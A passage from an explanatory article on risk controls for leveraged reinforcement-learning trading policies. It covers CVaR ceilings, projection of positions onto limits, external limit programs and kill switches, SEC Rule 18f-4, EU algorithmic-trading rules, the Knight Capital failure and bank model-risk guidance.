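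The risk-averse Q-learner that Qin and colleagues tested at five times leverage behaved a little like this. It held almost nothing in two of the coins but lost most of its money on BNB. It used a different risk measure, so the resemblance is only suggestive.

It works better to maximise profit under a ceiling on risk, for example by requiring daily CVaR to stay below 4% of equity. During training, the algorithm raises the weight on the penalty when the policy exceeds the ceiling and lowers it when the policy is below it. In the example, this leads to a leverage of 1.96, close to the 1.94 it would have reached if the record had shown the index's true excess return of 4%. The ceiling therefore nearly cancels the effect of the error that led the log-growth policy to a leverage of 3.5, and the account grows by 2.9% a year instead of shrinking by 1.8%.

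But the policy now depends on the volatility and the tail of the training data. If volatility doubles, the same position has a daily CVaR of 8%, twice the ceiling. CVaR at the 95% level is also only slightly higher when returns have fat tails. With a daily volatility of 1%, it is 2.06% for normal returns and 2.24% for the fat-tailed distribution used in the last section's simulations, even though only the second produces crashes like that of 1987. The difference is much clearer at the 99% level, where the figures are 2.67% and 4.04%, but only about 13 days in five years of data fall in that worst 1%.

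*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Chow and colleagues, 2022) describes a further problem with training on the tail. Ordinary CVaR training updates the policy using only its worst runs, which at the 5% level means 50 out of every 1,000. If the policy finds a safer way to behave, those runs seldom fall among the worst 50, so the algorithm rarely learns from them. The paper calls this "blindness to success". In one test, an agent could cross a maze by a short path past a guard, who sometimes imposed a large penalty, or by a long, safe path. Ordinary CVaR training did not teach the agent to take the long path.

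Their algorithm first learns from both good and bad runs, then gradually limits training to the worst ones. It also generates harsh conditions more often than they occur naturally. A trading developer can easily copy the first idea, but the second needs a simulator that can produce realistic crashes.

A drawdown penalty reduces the reward whenever the account falls further below its peak. To respond to the penalty, the policy needs information about that peak. An agent whose only inputs are prices, like Habibnia and Soltanzadeh's, must choose the same portfolio for the same prices whether its account is at a record high or 30% below one.

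### Correcting the portfolio before it trades

A designer can also let the policy propose anything and then replace the proposal with the nearest permitted portfolio, a step called projection. If w is the list of proposed positions, as multiples of equity, and x the corrected list, the program chooses x to

minimise Σ(xᵢ − wᵢ)², with Σ|xᵢ| ≤ 2 and every |xᵢ| ≤ 1

These limits allow a total leverage of 2 and no more than the account's equity in any one asset. Suppose the policy proposes positions, as multiples of equity, of 3 in a US index, 1 in a European index and −0.8 (a short position) in a Japanese index. The program cuts the US position to its cap of 1. That leaves 1 for the other two, whose sizes add up to 1.8, so the program reduces each by 0.4. The resulting positions are 1, 0.6 and −0.4. Shrinking all three in proportion to reach a total of 2 would have left 1.25 in the US index,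 above the cap.

Projection can damage a hedge. Suppose a policy buys one bank's stock worth 1.8 times the account's equity and shorts three other banks' stocks, each worth 0.6 times equity, so that market moves cancel out. If the limits are 1 times equity in any one stock and 4 times equity in total, the nearest permitted portfolio cuts the long position to 1 and leaves the shorts unchanged. The account then has an unintended net short position of 0.8 times its equity.

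The designer can avoid this by measuring distance as the variance of the difference between the two portfolios. If all four shares have the same volatility and a correlation of 0.8, the program then also cuts each short position to about 0.35, and the portfolio stays nearly balanced. However, the correction now relies on estimated correlations.

The simulator should apply the same correction during training, or the policy will hold portfolios that never occurred in training. Even then, a policy rewarded for profit will propose positions above the limit, because all such proposals earn the same reward and it has no incentive to reduce them. The limit therefore determines the position, so the designer should choose it as carefully as a position.

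Stress tests offer one way to choose it. Turning the liquidation formula around gives the highest leverage that survives a price fall of d with a maintenance margin of m:

L = 1 / (d(1 − m) + m)

For a repeat of the 29% fall in S&P 500 futures in 1987, this gives a leverage cap of 3.1 with a 5% margin and 2.8 with a 10% margin. At these caps the account survives but loses most of its money, 89% in the first case. An investor who wants to lose no more than half on such a day needs a cap of 1.7.

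### Limits in a separate program

A correction step inside the policy's software fails whenever that software does. In the fleet that Barton and colleagues studied, a quota error left most new positions without their stop-loss for two days. An outside limit runs as a separate program with its own price feed. It calculates leverage from the broker's record of positions, and it alone holds the credentials for sending orders. The policy submits requests to this program, and neither the policy's training nor its code can change the limits.

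The simplest limits outside the policy are a fixed cap on leverage and a fixed cap on the share of equity in any one asset. Neither depends on estimates, so bad data can't loosen them.

Volatility targeting sets leverage to a target volatility divided by the measured one. With a target of 16%, the account holds 1 times its equity when the index's volatility is 16% and 0.5 times when it is 32%. This works reasonably well because volatility is easy to measure and tends to persist from week to week. But at a measured volatility of 8%, the rule sets leverage to 2, so it also needs a fixed cap.

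A drawdown stop cuts or closes all positions once the account has fallen a set amount from its peak. How often the stop triggers depends mostly on leverage. The table uses the growth model, the index's true excess return of 4%, and a stop at a 20% drawdown measured against cash.

| Leverage | Index fall that triggers the stop, if the account doesn't trade | Average time until the stop triggers |
|---|---|---|
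| 0.78 | 26% | 4 years |
| 1.56 | 13% | 10 months |
| 3.5 | 6% | 8 weeks |

At a leverage of 3.5, the stop would close the account's positions several times a year, which is too often for an emergency measure. It also provides almost no evidence of whether the policy is right, because it would trigger after 43 trading days on average if the index really beat the interest rate by 9% a year, and after 39 if the true figure were 4%.

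A kill switch halts the policy altogether. It can cancel open orders, close positions, or do both, and the operator of a leveraged account needs to choose in advance. Cancelling orders alone leaves the account exposed to further falls with nobody managing it, while closing positions may mean selling when there are few buyers. FineFT's fallback policy takes over when the market looks unfamiliar, but a kill switch should depend on the state of the account, which anyone can check.

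### Selling at the worst moment

The usual objection to stop-losses is that they sell after prices have fallen and miss the recovery, as happened to funds that cut their positions in August 2007.

*When Do Stop-Loss Rules Stop Losses?* (Kaminski and Lo, 2014) examines when stop-loss rules help investors. If returns are independent from one period to the next and the asset earns more than cash, a stop always lowers the expected return, because the investor spends time out of a profitable asset. If falls tend to continue, a stop can help. On monthly US data from 1950 to 2004, some rules that moved from shares to bonds after losses earned an extra 0.5 to 1% a month while they were out of shares. An investor can't know in advance whether a fall will continue.

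An investor with debts may not be able to hold through a loss, because the lender can force a sale. In August 2007, a lender could have forced a fund to liquidate just before prices recovered, even if the fund meant to hold on. The investor's own stop-loss can sell part of the position earlier, at a time the investor chooses.

A risk limit can also act gradually. One common rule sets a floor for the account and invests a fixed multiple of the money above it. Suppose the account has $100,000, the floor is $70,000 and the multiple is 4, so it holds $120,000 of the index. After a 10% fall, the account has $88,000, the rule allows $72,000, and the investor sells $36,000. The account stays above its floor unless prices fall by more than 25% between two trades. But selling gradually still leaves less invested when prices recover, and if many funds follow the same rule, their sales push prices down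 and trigger more sales.

The better answer to the objection is to borrow so little that the stop rarely triggers. At half Kelly, it triggers once in four years, according to the table. A developer who relies on a stop to make a leverage of 3.5 safe will keep running into the objection in practice.

### Rule 18f-4

American law sets a risk limit outside the policy for funds open to the public. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 18f-4 in 2020 for mutual funds, exchange-traded funds and other registered funds that use derivatives, and required compliance from August 2022. Under the text in force in July 2026 (eCFR, *Exemption from the requirements of section 18 and section 61*), a fund must check its value at risk every business day, at 99% confidence over 20 trading days, using a model based on at least three years of data.

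Under the normal, relative test, the fund's VaR may not exceed 200% of the VaR of a reference portfolio, usually an unleveraged index. If the fund's risk manager reasonably decides that no suitable reference exists, an absolute VaR limit of 20% of the fund's net assets applies instead. The SEC had proposed limits of 150% and 15% in 2019.

For a fund that holds an index with volatility σ at leverage L, and ignoring the average return, the absolute limit means

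2.33 × L × σ × √(20/252) ≤ 20%

which works out to L ≤ 0.305/σ.

| Volatility in the model | Permitted leverage | Loss if the index falls 20.5% in a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.1 | 63% |
| 16% | 1.9 | 39% |
| 32% | 0.95 | 20% |

The limit is loosest when markets have been calm. The S&P 500's volatility was about 10% from 2004 to 2006, so a model fitted to that period would have allowed a leverage of about 3 at the start of 2007. The index then lost more than half its value between October 2007 and March 2009. In October 2008, volatility was around 80% a year, and at that level the formula permits a leverage of 0.38. A fund at its limit, with a model that followed recent volatility closely, would have had to sell about seven eighths of its positions by then. A model that averaged over three years would have lowered the limit more slowly and left the fund with too much debt for longer. The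 rule doesn't specify how a model should weigh old and recent data.

A fund that breaks the limit must return to it "promptly", with no fixed deadline, and in a way that serves its shareholders. If it is still over the limit after five business days, the risk manager must explain to the board how and by when the fund will comply. This extra time partly answers the objection about forced sales.

The relative test doesn't loosen in calm markets, because volatility appears on both sides and cancels. A fund tracking an index passes at up to 2x leverage in any market. But the test limits risk only relative to the reference, so a fund can hold one volatile share at 2x leverage and lose everything if the share halves in a day. In November 2026, Brian Daly, the SEC's director of investment management, ruled out funds offering three to five times the daily return of a single share. "The law says 2x;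 we are stopping at 2x", he told a conference (*The SEC’s Investment Management Chief Said 3x and 5x Single-Stock Leveraged ETFs*, 2026). Some issuers dispute that reading of the rule.

Neither test caps leverage directly. Suppose a fund under the absolute test holds shares worth 4 times its equity and shorts index futures worth the same amount. If each side has a volatility of 20% and their correlation is 0.95, the VaR is 17% and the fund passes with a total leverage of 8. If the correlation drops to 0.8, the VaR rises to 33%. The Chinese market-neutral products that collapsed in early 2024 had roughly this structure.

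The rule also requires two weekly tests. The fund must stress-test its portfolio against "extreme but plausible" market changes, accounting for correlations and for the payments it would owe its counterparties. The rule sets no maximum loss for this test, so the fund decides what result is acceptable. The fund must also compare each day's gain or loss with the one-day VaR and count the days when the loss exceeded the VaR. The person in charge of these tests cannot be the fund's portfolio manager.

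Counting the days when losses exceed the value-at-risk estimate catches errors in volatility quickly. At 99% confidence, an accurate model should produce about 2.5 such days a year, while a model that assumes two thirds of the true volatility would produce about 15. The count can't catch an error in the expected return, because if the index's true return is 5 points a year lower than the policy assumed, the expected number of such days rises only from 2.5 to about 2.6.

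These limits do not apply to several kinds of fund. Funds with derivatives exposure of no more than 10% of net assets need only written policies for managing the risk. Funds that already offered more than twice an index's return in October 2020 may continue to do so, provided they don't increase their leverage or change their index. The rule does not cover hedge funds and other private funds (Schulte Roth & Zabel, 2020). Situational Awareness, one such fund, would have had a 20-day VaR of about 131% of its equity at a leverage of 4 and Brown's assumed volatility of 50%.

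Public investors can also buy more leverage through other kinds of product. The Defiant's *SEC Clears 3x Bitcoin and Ether ETPs for Cboe Listing* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the SEC cleared two products for listing that aim for three times the daily return of Bitcoin and Ether futures. They are probably commodity pools, which don't register under the Investment Company Act and so aren't subject to Rule 18f-4. At a volatility of 50%, Bitcoin would have to beat cash by 37.5% a year for the typical holder of the Bitcoin product to break even.

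On 30 June 2026, the SEC asked for public comments on novel exchange-traded funds, and early responses were mostly hostile, according to *SEC's novel ETF review draws early pushback over prediction markets* (Williams, 2026). Daly said in November not to expect sweeping changes.

### The EU's rules for algorithmic trading

European rules concentrate on the orders a program sends. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) applies to investment firms that trade by algorithm, and has done so since January 2018. The UK kept its own version after leaving the EU. Under these rules a firm has to do the following:

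- test a new or substantially changed algorithm in an environment separate from live trading, and then deploy it under preset limits on order sizes, positions and venues;
- block orders with implausible prices, values or volumes, and cap the number of messages the system sends;
- disable a strategy that has repeated itself a set number of times until a member of staff turns it back on;
- set market and credit risk limits that reflect its capital;
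- be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders on every venue immediately, which the regulation calls kill functionality.

Once a year the firm must also run its systems at twice the highest number of messages, and twice the highest trading volume, of the previous six months. This tests whether the computers can handle a busy day, but it doesn't test whether the policy would behave sensibly on that day. The example policy, which trades index futures once a day at a leverage of 3.5, would pass because it sends only a few messages.

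Limits on individual orders may not stop the same policy, because it can build its $350,000 position from 35 orders of $10,000 at normal prices. The capital-based limits could stop it if the firm applies them to the total position. The kill function cancels orders but leaves positions open, so a firm would still need a way to reduce its leverage afterwards.

The testing requirement comes closest to a check on the policy itself, because the algorithm must keep working effectively in stressed markets. *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), covered ten firms that trade their own money. All of them had adequate pre-trade controls, but simulation testing at some lacked sophistication or covered too narrow a range of market scenarios. Firms that bought algorithms from outside relied on the vendor's tests. The better firms tested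 on especially stressed periods and added new ones soon after they happened. The FCA later disclosed in *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) that it had required formal undertakings, called attestations, from two firms. Ten firms are a small sample, but the review found weaknesses in testing, the part of the rules that matters most for a learned policy.

### Knight Capital

A 45-minute failure at the American broker Knight Capital on 1 August 2012 shows what these order controls are for. The firm started using new order-routing code that day. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, a technician had failed to copy the code to one of eight servers. The new code reused a switch that had once activated an old function, so customers' orders triggered the old function on the eighth server. That function kept sending orders without counting the shares it had already traded.

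While trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 companies' shares. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted long positions and $3.15 billion of short ones, and lost more than $460 million. The average trade was about 100 shares, so a cap on order size would have let nearly all of them through. A cap on the total position would have worked, but no automatic control enforced the $2 million limit Knight had assigned to the account that collected these trades. At that morning's average pace, the account would have passed the limit within a second.

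Staff also had no quick way to find the source. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which made the old function run on those too. A control that disabled any strategy after a set number of repeated executions would have stopped the orders even if nobody had found the cause, although Knight would still have had to sell whatever it had bought by then.

No learning was involved, and the fault was in the software around the trading rules. A leverage limit that exists only in a policy document would likewise fail to protect a reinforcement learning system.

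### Guidance for banks' models

Banks have broader guidance on models. In a 2011 letter, SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve asked banks to have independent experts challenge their models before and during use. That letter was the American reference for 15 years, until the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced it on 17 April 2026 with SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026). The new guidance keeps independent challenge, testing on new data and continued monitoring. Under it, banks are also asked to consider risks that several models share because they rely on the same data or assumptions. Such shared reliance led many funds to hold the same positions in 2007.

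The guidance is weaker than those principles suggest. The regulators expect it to matter mostly for banks with more than $30 billion of assets, and *Model Risk Management* (2026), the accompanying bulletin from the OCC, which regulates national banks, confirms that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for ignoring it. Regulators can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

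It covers AI models except generative and agentic ones, so it is unclear whether it covers a reinforcement learning policy. A policy that recommends portfolio weights to a trader looks like an ordinary quantitative model, but one that sends its own orders could count as agentic. In November 2026 the same regulator filled part of the gap with OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for bank examiners that covers market activities, among other uses. Its title is the Trump administration's name for AI. The OCC suggests that banks classify a system by the consequences of failure and how much freedom it has to act, rather than by its technical sophistication. A simple program that can start transactions may therefore need tighter controls than an advanced one that drafts documents.

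According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may document and test how it would detect a failure in a more consequential or autonomous system, suspend the system and recover. The law firm notes that the framework creates no enforceable requirements. A bank that lets a learned policy trade with borrowed money must still meet its capital rules, but the framework does not require it to put a leverage cap or a kill switch on that policy.
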